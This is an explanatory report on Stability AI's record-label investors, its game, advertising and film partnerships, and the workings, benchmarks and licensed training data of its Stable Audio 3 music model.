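Outsiders have had to guess what attracted the record companies to Stability AI. SiliconANGLE wrote that it was "presumably" the audio models, which is very likely right, since record companies have less obvious use for its image or 3D models.

Profit was probably not the record companies' main reason for taking shares. Even if an average stake grew tenfold, the gain of about $62 million would be modest for Universal, and most young companies never grow that much.

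A stronger possible motive is to help a licensed competitor to Suno succeed. In a related argument quoted by Music Business Worldwide, Stability AI said that AI built around artists "will only win if the product experience on a licensed platform is better" than on an unlicensed one. The record companies would benefit from a licensed platform's success because every musician who chose Stable Audio over an unlicensed tool would weaken that tool's business.

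A successful Stable Audio could also help Universal and Sony in court. One of the four fair use factors is how the copying affects the market for the original work, and record companies can argue that this market includes fees for AI training. That argument is easier to make if an AI company can point to a working product built only on licensed music. No record company has given this as a reason for investing, but the legal benefit would be worth far more to them than the likely profit on the shares.

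Shares in Stability AI are a poor hedge for record companies against losing to Suno, although some people might see the investment as a way to profit from AI if it takes business away from them. If the courts decide that training on music without permission is legal, training licences will lose much of their value, and so will Stability AI's main selling point to record companies. If Universal and Sony win, they and Stability AI should both gain. Shares in Suno would have been a better hedge, because they would probably rise if the record companies lost.

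Stability AI may also have negotiated the investments and the partnerships together. If it set the price in September 2025, as Forge's date suggests, it could have discussed joint development and shares with Universal and Warner at the same time, offering them a stake partly in return for their help. Akkaraju's comment that the investors bring "not only capital, but expertise, credibility, and direct connection to artists" fits this idea. Stability AI could have raised money elsewhere, but only a few companies could have given it the same standing with musicians. However, there is no direct evidence of such an exchange, and it would not explain Sony's investment.

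Universal and Sony are buying into Stability AI while still fighting another AI company, Suno, which they sued again 24 days after the round was announced. *The Labels Aren’t Fighting AI. They’re Buying Into It*, a Making Scene article for independent musicians, treats the round as a sign that the majors have changed sides, but its title is only half right.

### Open weights and closed services

The investment is somewhat at odds with Universal's approach to Udio. Udio's new platform will be a closed service, which people in the industry often call a "walled garden". Users will make and share music inside what Universal calls a protected environment, but they will not be able to download the songs they generate. Universal can then see how people use its catalogue and collect money for it.

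Stability AI does nearly the opposite with several of its music models by publishing their weights. It cannot easily see what people make with these models, and users can put the results anywhere, including on the streaming services where Universal's artists compete for listeners. It also has no practical way to recall a model after people have copied it, so if a published model had been trained on Universal's recordings, Universal could not undo that by ending the licence.

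Universal may be able to accept this mainly because Stability AI has no known right to train on Universal's catalogue, so its published models put that catalogue at little direct risk. Universal has much more to protect at Udio, where it has licensed its music.

Stability AI is also less open than its own description implies. In August it called Stable Audio 3.0 "a family of open-weight music models", but only three of the models have open weights, and the largest is a paid product under tighter control, according to Developments Today's *Stability AI pushes music generation into longer formats*. Stability AI could likewise keep the weights private for any model it develops with Universal. The two companies have not said whether it will.

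The customers are different too. Udio's platform is for fans who want to play with existing music, which they can do without downloading anything. A producer who makes a bass line with AI has to export it to use it in a finished record. A professional tool that didn't allow this would be almost useless, so Universal must have accepted that users will export the music they make with these tools.

Some of the conflict remains. An open model trained without Universal's recordings can still help people produce huge numbers of songs that compete with Universal's, a harm that Universal and Sony call market dilution in their case against Suno. Licensing training data addresses the complaint that an AI company took music without permission, but it does not reduce the number of new songs. Universal has not publicly explained how it reconciles the two positions.

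### Three competitors with stakes in one supplier

Universal, Sony and Warner compete for artists and listeners, and they now all own part of a company that hopes to sell tools to their artists. This could cause practical problems. For instance, Stability AI plans to learn from both Universal's and Warner's musicians, and each company will want to keep its unreleased music and future plans from the other. The contracts presumably cover confidentiality, but the terms are not public. The three companies have some experience of sharing an AI partner, since each signed a separate agreement with Klay.

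No regulator or competitor appears to have raised a competition-law objection to the Series B. The closest is Suno's defence, reported by PayAuthors, that Universal and Sony are engaging in copyright misuse by acting to extend a monopoly over music. Copyright misuse is a defence under US law that can stop an owner from enforcing a copyright while using it to gain power beyond what the law grants. Suno's accusation concerns the record companies' conduct towards Suno, and the court has not yet ruled on it.

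## What does Stability AI do for games, film and advertising?

Outside music, Stability AI makes models for images, video and 3D objects, and its staff adapt them to individual clients' material. Its clearest results are in advertising, where an agency owned by its investor WPP has described finished work for a named retailer. Its partnership with Electronic Arts (EA) began with plans in October 2025, and neither company appears to have named a finished tool or a game since. The film director James Cameron sits on Stability AI's board, but the company's published customer stories don't include any film productions.

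### Surface materials for Electronic Arts

EA (2025) announced on 23 October 2025 that it would develop AI models, tools and workflows with Stability AI. One of the first projects is to create surface materials faster. EA's artists need these materials because a game computes the colour of every visible point from the changing light that falls on it. The usual method, physically based rendering (PBR), describes a surface with several flat images wrapped around the object. These images record the surface's base colour, how rough and how metallic each part is, and which way its small bumps face.

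A photograph mixes all of this together. A white shirt in shadow looks grey, for example, and if a program copies that grey into the base colour, the shirt will still look shaded when the player walks into the sun. EA therefore wants tools that generate textures whose colour stays accurate in any lighting, so that a football shirt, for instance, looks right under floodlights.

In the other, longer-term project, the companies want to explore AI systems that can preview a whole 3D environment from a series of written prompts, so artists can try out ideas before building anything. Stability AI said its 3D research team would work directly with EA's artists and developers on both projects.

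Neither Stability AI nor EA said whose material would be used to train the models. The Next Web reported, without citing a source, that EA's deal was to build them on its own catalogue and intellectual property. That is plausible, since EA has more than 40 years of games to draw on and would want results in its own style, but it is unconfirmed. EA's artwork might be used only to adapt a model already trained on other material.

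There is also no public evidence that EA has used the results in a game. The August 2026 funding announcement calls EA a strategic partner but mentions nothing the two companies have finished. EA has a working tool called HeadStart, which turns photographs into players' likenesses, but developed it before the partnership.

### From one picture to a 3D object

In the same month as the EA announcement, researchers at Stability AI and the University of Tübingen published a model that tackles much the same problem. Engelhardt, Boss and colleagues (2025), in *SViM3D*, describe how it turns one picture of an object into a 3D version with PBR materials. Nothing suggests that EA uses this particular model, but it shows what Stability AI's 3D team could do at the time. It works like this:

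1. The user supplies the picture and a path for an imaginary camera, with 21 positions around the object.
2. Starting from noise, the model generates a short video of the object as the camera would see it from those positions. The researchers built it on an existing video model, which had already learned how things look when a camera moves past them.
3. For each position, the model produces the ordinary picture together with its base colour, its roughness and metal content, and the direction each bit of surface faces. It generates all of these at once, which helps them agree with each other.
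4. A second program estimates the lighting and then adjusts a 3D shape until it looks like the 21 generated views.
5. The program converts the shape into a mesh, a surface made of small polygons, and saves the materials as flat textures. Ordinary graphics software can then use the object.

The views take 20 seconds to generate and the 3D object another 15 minutes. The researchers rendered each training object under four kinds of light to teach the model to separate materials from lighting. The object's materials stayed the same each time, so the model could learn which differences came from the light.

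The generated views never match perfectly, and even slight differences blur the finished object. The program therefore relies most on surfaces that face the camera and allows for small distortions between views. When Engelhardt and colleagues switched off that allowance, the finished object's score fell from 22.4 to 13.7.

These scores are in decibels and measure how closely an image matches the correct one. Higher is better, and 10 more decibels mean roughly a tenth of the squared error. The main results were:

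| Test | SViM3D | Best competing result |
|---|---|---|
| Base colour, from the side shown in the picture | 28.7 | 20.6 |
| Base colour, across all 21 views | 18.3 | 18.1 |
| Ordinary colour, across all 21 views | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| Real objects from new viewpoints | 19.3 | 16.8 |
| Real objects under new lighting | 21.9 | 20.1 |

The first three rows come from a set of 315 computer-made objects and the last two from scans and photographs of real ones. SViM3D's big lead in the first row almost disappears in the second, so it is much better at estimating the materials visible in a picture than at predicting hidden ones. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a picture of a toy's front gives little information about its back, and a believable back will score badly if the real one looks different. In the last three rows, the only competitors were Stability AI's own earlier models, so those results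 show progress within the company more than its standing in the field.

The model also has practical limits. It handles single objects, and it cannot represent transparent materials such as glass.

### Is it still competitive?

Stability AI probably no longer leads in making a 3D object from one picture. Other developers' systems have since got better at generating shape and materials together without first making a video. *Native and Compact Structured Latents for 3D Generation* introduced one of them, TRELLIS 2, in December 2025. In August 2026, Singh, Stoppa and colleagues presented Apple's system in *Luce*. It beat TRELLIS 2 on a test with 412 toys, scoring 21.0 against 29.2 on a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better.

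Apple's researchers did not include SViM3D or any other Stability AI model in that comparison. But SViM3D's 15 minutes is slow, even allowing for different hardware, because Luce can produce a textured mesh in 76 seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip and a version without a mesh in about 7 seconds.

*ReLi3D* (Dihlmann, Boss and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 paper by Stability AI researchers, describes a newer model that builds an object with PBR materials in about 0.3 seconds and works best from several photographs. The researchers argue that separating material from light is "fundamentally ill-posed" with a single picture, because many combinations of the two would produce the same image. More viewpoints rule some of these out. This could suit a games company copying a real shirt or table, which it can photograph from every side, but it helps less with an object that exists only as a drawing.

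Most of the models that Stability AI offers to customers are older. Its *Stable 3D* page lists six models, but not SViM3D or ReLi3D. SPAR3D, from January 2025, is probably the most capable of the six for single pictures. According to *SPAR3D* (Huang, Boss and colleagues, 2025), the model first generates 512 coloured points in the rough shape of the object and then builds a detailed mesh around them, all in 0.7 seconds. An artist who dislikes the back of the object can move or recolour the points and get a new mesh in 0.3 seconds. On one standard test, its shapes had an average error of 0.120, compared with 0.135 for the next best model. That was a good result in early 2025, but the comparison did not include TRELLIS 2 or Luce.

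When it announced the EA partnership, Stability AI said that three of its models were among the ten most-liked image-to-3D models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The likes show that many people have tried the models, but they are weaker evidence of current quality because older models have had longer to collect them.

### WPP and the Argos characters

WPP, which owns advertising agencies around the world, announced an investment in Stability AI and a partnership with it on 5 March 2025. WPP (2025) did not disclose how much it invested. The £300 million a year it mentioned is its total spending on AI and technology.

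WPP's staff can use Stability AI's models through WPP Open, the software platform on which they plan and produce campaigns. The companies also set up a joint research programme, to which WPP contributes its knowledge of what advertisers need. Stability AI later made its services for business clients available through the same platform.

The best-documented campaign is for the British retailer Argos, whose television adverts feature two animated toys, a small dinosaur called Trevor and a doll called Connie. Argos wanted to use them in posts about events such as a Formula 1 weekend, but conventional 3D animation was too slow. According to WPP's *Two truths and a lie about Generative AI* (2025), its agency T&P worked with Argos to train custom models on the characters. The models learned Trevor's proportions and that he can't hold things as a person would. Stuart Foy, a designer at T&P, said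 they also learned the film grain and subtle shadows of the original animation.

WPP says the models produced images that looked like screenshots from the adverts "in minutes instead of months". This somewhat exaggerates the saving, because the same article describes the conventional process as taking weeks, and the comparison is between still pictures and animation. The estimate also excludes the time T&P spent training and correcting the models, which WPP calls highly iterative. There are no figures for cost, sales or audience response. WPP described the work in a joint webinar with Stability AI but did not specify how much of the training Stability AI's staff did.

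According to Stability AI's *Customer Stories*, the Latin American online marketplace Mercado Libre increased the click-through rate of its adverts by 25% with a system that uses Stable Diffusion. If 100 of every 10,000 viewers had clicked before, 125 would now. The summary leaves out what the new adverts were compared with, so better pictures may not account for the whole increase.

HubSpot, which makes marketing software, reported 150% growth in image generation. Its customers can ask for a picture to go with a blog post, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large makes it in the background, according to AWS's *HubSpot case study*. The growth figure measures how much people use the feature, not whether the pictures bring in business.

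Mercado Libre built its system with a partner of Amazon's cloud service, and HubSpot uses the model through that service. The strongest numbers therefore come from companies that used Stability AI's general models, and don't measure how well its own staff can tailor a model to a client.

### The professional services arm

Stability AI plans to spend part of the new $76 million on this tailoring work. In 2025 it began selling it as Stability AI Solutions, which combines custom models with staff to build and support them. Stability AI initially offered four services for marketing and design:

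- turning one product photograph into many versions with different backgrounds, lighting or human models
- generating pictures and sound in a brand's established style
- developing product designs from sketches
- training models on a mascot or a person's likeness, with permission from whoever holds the rights

It said versions for entertainment and gaming were still in development.

The work usually starts with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. Dennis Niedworok, who leads Stability AI's applied research team, said at the WPP webinar that his staff study a client's brand guidelines, select images that show the brand's photographic style, colours and general look, and train the model on them. The client's designers then judge the results over several rounds.

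One model is rarely enough for a whole campaign. Stability AI's *The brands leading AI adoption don't just prompt for on-brand creative* uses an invented sock company to show how the team combines several models and editing tools into a repeatable process, then builds an interface for it. The team learned the value of the interface from an early client, a mobile phone manufacturer, which was impressed by the system but asked, "How do we use it?"

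Clients can run the finished system on their own computers, which could help studios and games companies keep unreleased work private. The service also includes indemnification, a promise to cover a client's losses from certain legal claims, though the public description doesn't list them. That promise could be important because fine-tuning a model on pictures the client owns doesn't remove what the model learned earlier, possibly from other people's work.

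This business lets Stability AI charge for something that people cannot download for free. But it needs skilled staff for each new client, and the company has not published the size of the team, its revenue or its prices.

Smaller customers could use Brand Studio, which Stability AI launched in April 2026. The basic version costs $50 a month, while custom brand models come with a business contract at a negotiated price. The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Brand Studio for brand-consistent image generation* reported that the software can choose between Stable Diffusion and other companies' models for each task. This is sensible for customers, but it suggests Stability AI no longer expects its own image models to be best for every job. After the August funding round, the menu on Stability AI's home page did not include Brand Studio, although the page still advertised image tools for marketing.

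### James Cameron and visual effects

Stability AI (2024) announced on 24 September 2024 that Cameron had joined its board. He later said he wanted to learn how developers work and what it costs to build a model for a specific purpose, and then to integrate such models into visual effects production. JoBlo's *James Cameron wonders if AI could be used to cut the budget* quotes him as saying the industry must halve the cost of effects-heavy films if it wants to keep making them.

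Cameron insists that this does not mean dismissing half the artists. He told a podcast in April 2025 that he meant "doubling their speed to completion on a given shot", after which they could move on to other work, according to TheWrap's *James Cameron Reveals What Makes Him Hopeful Yet ‘Queasy’ About AI*. Studios can cut costs this way and keep all the artists only if they order many more shots. If each shot takes half the labour and the number of shots stays the same, a studio saves money by employing fewer people or the same people for less time.

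He also argued that the law should judge whether an AI system's output is too close to an existing work, and should not restrict what the system learns from. He compared training to the way he had absorbed the styles of directors such as Stanley Kubrick. This view suits Stability AI, which has defended training on copyrighted works without permission. But Cameron said people who generate pictures "in the style of" a living filmmaker make him "a little bit queasy".

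Cameron is much stricter about actors. In a CBS News interview in late 2025, he called generating a performer or a performance from a text prompt "horrifying", as TheWrap's *James Cameron Says Using Generative AI to Create Characters Is ‘Horrifying’* reported. He regards this as the opposite of the approach in his *Avatar* films, which use computers to turn real actors' performances into alien characters.

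James Cameron said in Bolavip's *James Cameron says he may explore ethical generative AI* that generative AI "may" help him make future *Avatar* films faster, but current tools are not built to fit into high-end effects work. Stability AI's Stable Video 4D, for example, takes a video of one object and generates only five frames, about a fifth of a second in a cinema, from each of eight new angles.

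Stability AI advertises image and video tools for tasks from storyboarding to colour grading, the adjustment of a film's colours after shooting. It has not named a film or series that used them. Popverse's *Avatar creator James Cameron is cautiously pro-generative AI* notes that Cameron's support for the technology has not extended to his own films.

On 16 September 2026, three weeks after the funding round, his company Lightstorm Vision announced that it had bought a different AI business, Outsyders (Chitwood, 2026, *James Cameron's Lightstorm Acquires AI-Driven 3D Tech Company Outsyders*). Outsyders converts ordinary films into stereoscopic 3D, with a separate image for each eye, which is a different task from building 3D objects. Unlike Stability AI, it has named productions to its credit. According to Фильм Про's *Джеймс Кэмерон углубляется в изучение ИИ и 3D*, a Russian news report,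 it has worked on 3D versions of Disney's *Lilo & Stitch* and *Moana*, and with Lightstorm on a Billie Eilish concert film that Cameron co-directed.

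## How does Stability AI's music model work?

Stable Audio 3 takes a written description and a length and produces a stereo recording of instrumental music or a sound effect. A user might ask for two minutes of hypnotic techno or five seconds of a closing door. Stability AI launched the model on 20 May 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks*, and sells it as Stable Audio 3.0. It comes in several sizes, and the larger ones can make tracks up to 6 minutes 20 seconds long. That is twice the limit of Stable Audio 2.5, which came out in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Stable Audio 3.0 with up to six minute tracks*.

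*Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a technical report by the company's researchers, describes a latent diffusion model. Like Stable Diffusion, the model starts from random noise and works on a compressed version of the result. A network called a transformer turns the noise into compressed sound, and a decoder expands that into a recording. An encoder compresses existing recordings, both for training the model and for editing.

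Most music generators follow one of two designs, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026). Some are language models that predict a track piece by piece, much as a chatbot predicts words. Others, including Stable Audio, are latent diffusion models, which work on the whole track at once.

### Compressing the sound

A digital recording is a long list of numbers called samples. Stable Audio uses the standard rate of 44,100 samples per second for each of its two stereo channels. Its longest track lasts 380 seconds and so contains about 33.5 million samples, far too many for a transformer to handle directly.

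The encoder replaces every 4,096 samples with one frame, a list of 256 numbers that covers both channels. At 44,100 samples per second, each second of audio becomes about 10.77 frames, and the full 380 seconds become about 4,091. Those frames contain about 1.05 million numbers in total, 1/32 as many as the original audio.

The number of frames matters because a transformer compares frames with each other, and 4,091 frames make nearly 17 million pairs. Some earlier systems used one frame for every 1,024 samples, which would give four times as many frames and sixteen times as many pairs. The stronger compression is one reason the smaller versions can run on ordinary computers.

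The encoder shortens the recording in two stages. It first cuts the sound into patches of 256 samples per channel. It then adds an empty slot after every 16 patches, and a small transformer fills each slot with information from the patches around it. The encoder keeps only the filled slots as its frames. The decoder reverses this, expanding each frame into 16 patches and then into samples.

The researchers trained the encoder and decoder together, as an autoencoder. The basic test was whether the decoder could rebuild a recording from its frames. Several further tests gave the frames a useful structure:

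- A very simple formula had to be able to read from a frame which notes were sounding and how the loudness was split between left and right.
- A small diffusion model, trained at the same time, had to be able to generate frames.
- Another network had to be able to tell whether the frames, the recording and a caption belonged together.

The transformer has to generate new frames that sound like music, which is presumably easier if the numbers already relate to notes and captions. A compressed format meant only to save space would not need that relationship. Once the autoencoder worked, the researchers froze its weights and trained the transformer separately.

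### Turning noise into music

The transformer starts with frames of pure noise and passes them through 20 to 26 blocks, depending on the size of the model. In each block, a calculation called attention lets every frame draw on all the others, so a drum pattern in the third minute can match one in the first. The two larger models calculate two sets of attention and subtract one from the other, which cancels what they have in common and leaves the more specific connections.

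T5Gemma, an existing language model from Google, converts the prompt into lists of numbers. Every block uses these lists, along with the requested length and the amount of noise still in the frames.

The length also determines how many frames the transformer starts with. For a 30-second clip, it starts with enough frames for 36 seconds and then cuts off the last six seconds, which leave room for the sound to end naturally. Varying the number of frames is new in Stable Audio 3. Version 2.5 always generated 190 seconds, so most of the computation for a short clip produced silence. When Evans and colleagues made version 2.5 generate only 20 seconds, the quality collapsed.

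The time saved is small on a data-centre chip, where the medium-sized model makes a 20-second clip in 0.62 seconds, compared with 0.85 seconds for version 2.5. It matters more on a laptop, where the small model can make a five-second sound in 0.7 seconds and a two-minute track in 5.9 seconds using only a MacBook Pro's main processor.

### The training objective

The transformer learns by a method called flow matching. The computer takes a real recording in compressed form and mixes it with noise:

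xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

Here x₀ is the compressed recording, ε (epsilon) is random noise of the same size, and t is the noise level, from 0 to 1. The mixture, xₜ, is the clean recording when t is 0 and pure noise when t is 1.

The model sees the mixture and has to predict the difference between the noise and the recording, ε − x₀. Training adjusts its weights to make this error as small as possible on average:

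error = ‖ v(xₜ, t, c) − (ε − x₀) ‖²

In this formula, v is the model's prediction and c is the other information the model receives, such as the prompt and the length. The double bars with the small 2 mean that the error in each number is squared and the results are added up.

Suppose one number in the recording is 0.8, the matching noise is −0.4 and t is 0.75. The mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4), or −0.1, and the correct prediction is −0.4 − 0.8, or −1.2. If the model predicts this correctly, it can recover the original number by subtracting t times the prediction from the mixture: −0.1 − 0.75 × (−1.2) = 0.8.

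The model cannot do this perfectly from heavy noise, because many different recordings could have produced the same mixture. It therefore takes a small step towards its current prediction, makes a new prediction from there and repeats. A model trained only in this way needs 50 to 100 steps per track.

Evans and colleagues made two changes to the standard method. In each batch of training examples, they paired every recording with the noise closest to it, which makes the paths from noise to sound shorter and means they cross less often. They also added more noise to longer recordings. Neighbouring parts of a long track resemble each other, so the model could otherwise reconstruct a noisy passage from its surroundings without learning much.

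### From 50 steps to eight

Two more training stages make the model faster. The first is a distillation warm-up of 10,000 training steps. A fixed copy of the model, called the teacher, generates tracks in 15 generation steps. The model being trained, called the student, receives a partly finished version of one of these tracks and learns to produce the teacher's final result in one step.

The student learns to jump, but its results lack fine detail. Its training again penalises squared errors, which it keeps low by producing something close to the average of several plausible sounds, and averaging several crisp drum hits produces a dull one.

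Adversarial training, the second stage, restores the detail. It adds a discriminator, a network that compares a real recording with one generated from the same prompt. The discriminator learns to score the real recording higher, while the generator learns to raise the score of its own. The discriminator also has to tell correct prompts from mismatched ones, so its scores don't depend on sound quality alone. Another network, CLAP, measures how well each generated recording fits its prompt.

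In this stage, real recordings replace the teacher as the standard, so the finished model can be better than the one it started from.

The model can then make a track in a single step, but the result is poor, so Stability AI uses eight steps in a procedure called ping-pong sampling. The model estimates the finished track, adds fresh noise at a lower level than before, and estimates again. Because it makes a complete estimate each time, it can correct earlier mistakes.

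These results are for two-minute tracks generated by the medium model on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. The last column gives the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), which measures how much a set of generated tracks differs from a set of real ones, so lower is better.

| Training | Steps | Time | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching only | 50 | 3.87 seconds | 0.143 |
| All three stages | 1 | 0.27 seconds | 0.258 |
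| All three stages | 8 | 0.78 seconds | 0.107 |

The extra training made the model about five times faster and improved its score. The large model sped up by about the same factor, but its score improved less, from 0.116 to 0.101.

### Replacing or extending part of a recording

Stable Audio 3 can also change part of an existing recording, a technique called inpainting. The user marks the section to replace. The encoder compresses the whole recording, and the software blanks out the frames in the marked section. Every block of the transformer then receives the remaining frames and a mask, which is a list of ones and zeros that indicates which frames to keep and which to generate. To extend a recording, the user keeps all of it and marks the empty time after the end.

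The model learned this during flow matching. In 80% of training examples, the mask covered everything, so the model had to generate the whole track. In another 10% it covered between one and ten separate sections, and in the last 10% everything after a certain point. The full training objective therefore has two parts:

error = (1/G) · Σ ‖ v − (ε − x₀) ‖² over the generated frames + (1/K) · Σ ‖ v − (ε − x₀) ‖² over the kept frames

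G is the number of frames to generate, K is the number to keep, and Σ sums the errors over the frames in each group. Averaging the two groups separately makes sense because the gap is often short. If a user replaces four seconds of a two-minute track, the kept frames make up about 97% of the total, so a bad replacement would barely change a single average over all the frames.

Evans and colleagues tested the models on two-minute tracks by replacing a random section that made up between 2% and 20% of each track. The new sections had an FAD of 0.040 with both the medium and large models, and 0.086 with the small one. Continuing a track from its opening was harder, as one would expect, because the model has music on only one side to guide it. The scores were 0.084 for medium, 0.078 for large and 0.130 for small.

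The researchers did not compare these results with any other company's editing tool. FAD is also a limited test of an edit, because a listener may notice a clumsy join even if the new section sounds like real music. In informal listening, the researchers found the small model's transitions less smooth than the other models'.

### The four models

Stability AI released the model in three sizes. The small size has two versions, one for music and one for sound effects, because training a single small model on both made its music less coherent. The medium and large models generate both.

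| | Small (two versions) | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the transformer | 459 million | 1.4 billion | 2.7 billion |
| Weights in the autoencoder | 108 million | 852 million | 852 million |
| Maximum length | 2 minutes | 6 min 20 s | 6 min 20 s |
| Time for the maximum length (H200 chip) | 0.44 seconds | 1.31 seconds | 1.80 seconds |
| Graphics memory needed | 2.4 GB | 6.5 GB | 9.0 GB |
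| Weights published? | Yes | Yes | No |

The medium model fits on a common gaming graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The researchers' laptop timings cover only the small model.

Stability AI calls the model family open-weight but keeps the large model private. According to the company's *Stable Audio 3.0* product page, businesses can license the large model to run on their own computers, and developers can send prompts to Stability AI's servers from their own software.

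Listeners did not clearly prefer the large model to the medium one, even though the large model's transformer has almost twice as many weights. People who download the medium model may therefore get music that is about as good.

### How good is the music?

Almost all the detailed evidence on quality comes from Stability AI's own researchers. To test music, they gave each model the human-written captions for 424 instrumental tracks from the Song Describer Dataset and compared the results with the real tracks. They also asked 14 people to rate samples for overall quality, fit with the prompt, and musicality, meaning coherent melodies and harmonies.

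The competitors were ACE-Step 1.5 and DiffRhythm 2, two models that anyone can download. For two-minute tracks, the average ratings, presumably out of five, were:

| Model | Overall quality | Fit with prompt | Musicality | FAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Audio 3 large | 3.95 | 3.80 | 4.30 | 0.101 |
| Stable Audio 3 medium | 4.20 | 4.25 | 4.15 | 0.107 |
| Stable Audio 3 small | 3.20 | 3.60 | 3.15 | 0.145 |
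| Stable Audio 2.5 | 3.90 | 4.30 | 3.70 | 0.106 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 3.35 | 3.30 | 3.15 | 0.193 |
| DiffRhythm 2 | 3.05 | 2.10 | 2.60 | 0.293 |

The listening test was small. Evans and colleagues do not give the number of ratings per model, but every average is a multiple of 0.05, as it would be with 20 ratings. Individual ratings varied by nearly a point on either side of the average, so with only 20 of them, a gap of less than about half a point between two models could easily be due to chance.

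By that standard, the medium and large models make tracks that are more musical than either competitor's. The large model's tracks are probably also more musical than version 2.5's. But the test can't distinguish the medium model from the large one, or show that either has better overall quality than version 2.5. The small model did about as well as ACE-Step, which is a good result for a model that runs on a laptop.

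The automatic scores are weaker evidence. Modrzejewski and colleagues warn that FAD depends heavily on the choice of reference recordings and on the network that analyses them, and that it only weakly matches human preferences for music. For example, the small model has a clearly better FAD than ACE-Step, but listeners rated the two about equally.

The researchers also used a CLAP network to score how well each track matched its prompt. All the Stable Audio models scored between 0.390 and 0.395, while ACE-Step scored 0.321. Stable Audio 3 may have an advantage here because its training rewarded high scores from a similar network. Listeners thought the small model followed prompts less well than version 2.5, but again the scores didn't reflect this difference.

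To test sound effects, Evans and colleagues generated five-second clips from 393 captions in a BBC archive. The large model had a better (lower) FAD than Woosh Flow, the competitor that listeners liked best, at 0.358 versus 0.580. Listeners rated overall quality similarly, giving the large model 3.60, the medium model 3.65 and Woosh Flow 3.45. Woosh Flow's clips often lack part of the frequency range, which worsens FAD more than it lowers listeners' ratings.

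Evans and colleagues describe their results as "state-of-the-art", but they compared Stable Audio 3 only with open models and Stability AI's own earlier ones, not with commercial services such as Suno. ACE-Step and DiffRhythm were at some disadvantage because their developers built them for full songs with vocals, and the test used only instrumental prompts.

### No singing, and trouble with long tracks

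Stable Audio 3 does not make songs with vocals. This was a design choice, since ACE-Step and other open models can generate singing. Stability AI tells users to "stick to instrumental prompts" in its guide *Make your first mix with Stable Audio*. One sample prompt on its product page includes a choir that "chants mournfully", so the model may be able to produce a choral background, but a songwriter cannot give it lyrics and expect to hear them.

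The lack of vocals makes the model less useful to someone who wants a finished pop song, but a producer who already has a singer may only need the backing track. It also means the model can't imitate a famous singer's voice, which probably makes it easier for record companies to support.

The model follows prompts least closely at its maximum length. The medium model's CLAP score, which measures how well the audio matches the prompt, is 0.390 for two-minute tracks but 0.275 for tracks of 6 minutes 20 seconds. Evans and colleagues think this is because most of the long recordings in the training data were ambient or classical music. If someone asks for six minutes of drum and bass, the requested length can push the model towards something slow and quiet. The model can produce the advertised six minutes, but a user who cares about the style would do better to ask for two or three and then extend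 the track.

Very short music clips also scored somewhat worse. The researchers attributed this to the test, which compared the clips with excerpts from full songs, whereas most short training examples were loops.

In their tests, the researchers started every music prompt with the labels "TrackType: Music, VocalType: Instrumental". They found that this improved quality significantly, and they recommend that everyone do the same.

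### The plugin

Most producers record, edit and mix music in software called a digital audio workstation (DAW). Stability AI released a test version of a DAW plugin on 18 August 2026, a week before it announced the funding round. Stability AI's *Sharing a new way to work with Stable Audio* explains that the plugin appears as an instrument on a track. The musician types a prompt, chooses a length and can save several attempts to compare. The results are ordinary audio that the musician can cut, process and mix with other tracks.

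The plugin can also match the project's tempo. The model described in the technical report has no separate tempo control, but some of its training captions included the beats per minute, so the plugin probably adds the tempo to the prompt.

The first version of the plugin runs only on Macs. According to Stability AI's *Stable Audio DAW Plugin Guide*, it works with Logic Pro, Ableton Live, Cubase and Reaper, but not yet with Pro Tools, which is standard in many professional studios. It includes the medium model and the small sound-effects model, which both run on the musician's own computer. The large model runs on Stability AI's servers, and the musician has to log in and spend credits to use it. The company has not published a price for the plugin itself, according to Dubspot's *Stable Audio Plugin*.

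At launch, the plugin could only make new audio from text. Stability AI plans to release Windows and Pro Tools versions, and to add the option to start from an existing recording and inpainting, which regenerates part of a track. Until inpainting is added, a musician who wants to use Stable Audio to replace four bars of a song has to leave their audio software and use the website.

### The website and its new beta

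StableAudio.com already let people generate music from a prompt in a web browser. The new version, which Stability AI launched in beta with the plugin, adds a simple four-track studio. Users can start with one finished mix or ask for separate parts, an option the company calls experimental. The length menu goes up to three minutes, according to Dubspot, but the site also advertises tracks of up to six minutes.

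From there, users have four ways to generate more audio, each of which costs credits:

- add a part, such as percussion, that fits what is already there
- make a new version of one track and leave the others alone
- replace a section of a track
- extend a track to a chosen length, with a proper ending

Cutting, copying, reversing and mixing are free because they only rearrange existing sound. If all four tracks are full, users can merge two of them to make room. They can download the result as one file or as separate tracks and continue working on it in a digital audio workstation.

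The site also has a chat box where users can request changes such as less bass or a later build-up. Evans and colleagues left this kind of editing out of Stable Audio 3 because it usually requires training data with a separate recording of each instrument. They also do not describe a way to add a matching part to existing tracks. The website must therefore use something beyond the published method, perhaps additional models or a language model that rewrites the user's request as a new prompt. Someone who downloads the open weights can replace and extend sections, but probably will not get everything the website offers.

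Another planned feature would let users hum a melody or beatbox a rhythm to guide the result, as 24matins reported in October 2026. That could be more useful to musicians than longer tracks, because a tune is hard to describe in words. The version in the technical report lacks this feature, but Evans and colleagues suggest that developers could add such controls by training the model further.

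## Whose music was the model trained on?

Stability AI trained Stable Audio 3 on about 1.28 million recordings, and there is no sign that any of them came from the three major labels' catalogues. Nearly two thirds came from AudioSparx, a Florida company that licenses the work of independent artists and production composers. The rest came from Freesound, a website where people share recordings for reuse. Stability AI called all of this "fully licensed data" in its funding announcement, but Evans and colleagues described it more exactly in their technical report as "licensed and Creative Commons data".

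### What "fully licensed" covers

Creative Commons licences are standard permissions that a creator can attach to a work. Anyone may then use the work on the stated conditions, without asking or paying. "Fully licensed" is therefore defensible, but many people would take it to mean that Stability AI had negotiated and paid for every recording. For more than a third of the files, it had no need to do either:

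| Source | Files | Share of files | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSparx | 806,284 | 63% | Contract with the library |
| Freesound, CC0 | 266,324 | 21% | The creator gives up all rights, as far as the law allows |
| Freesound, CC BY | 194,840 | 15% | Anyone may use the recording if they credit the creator |
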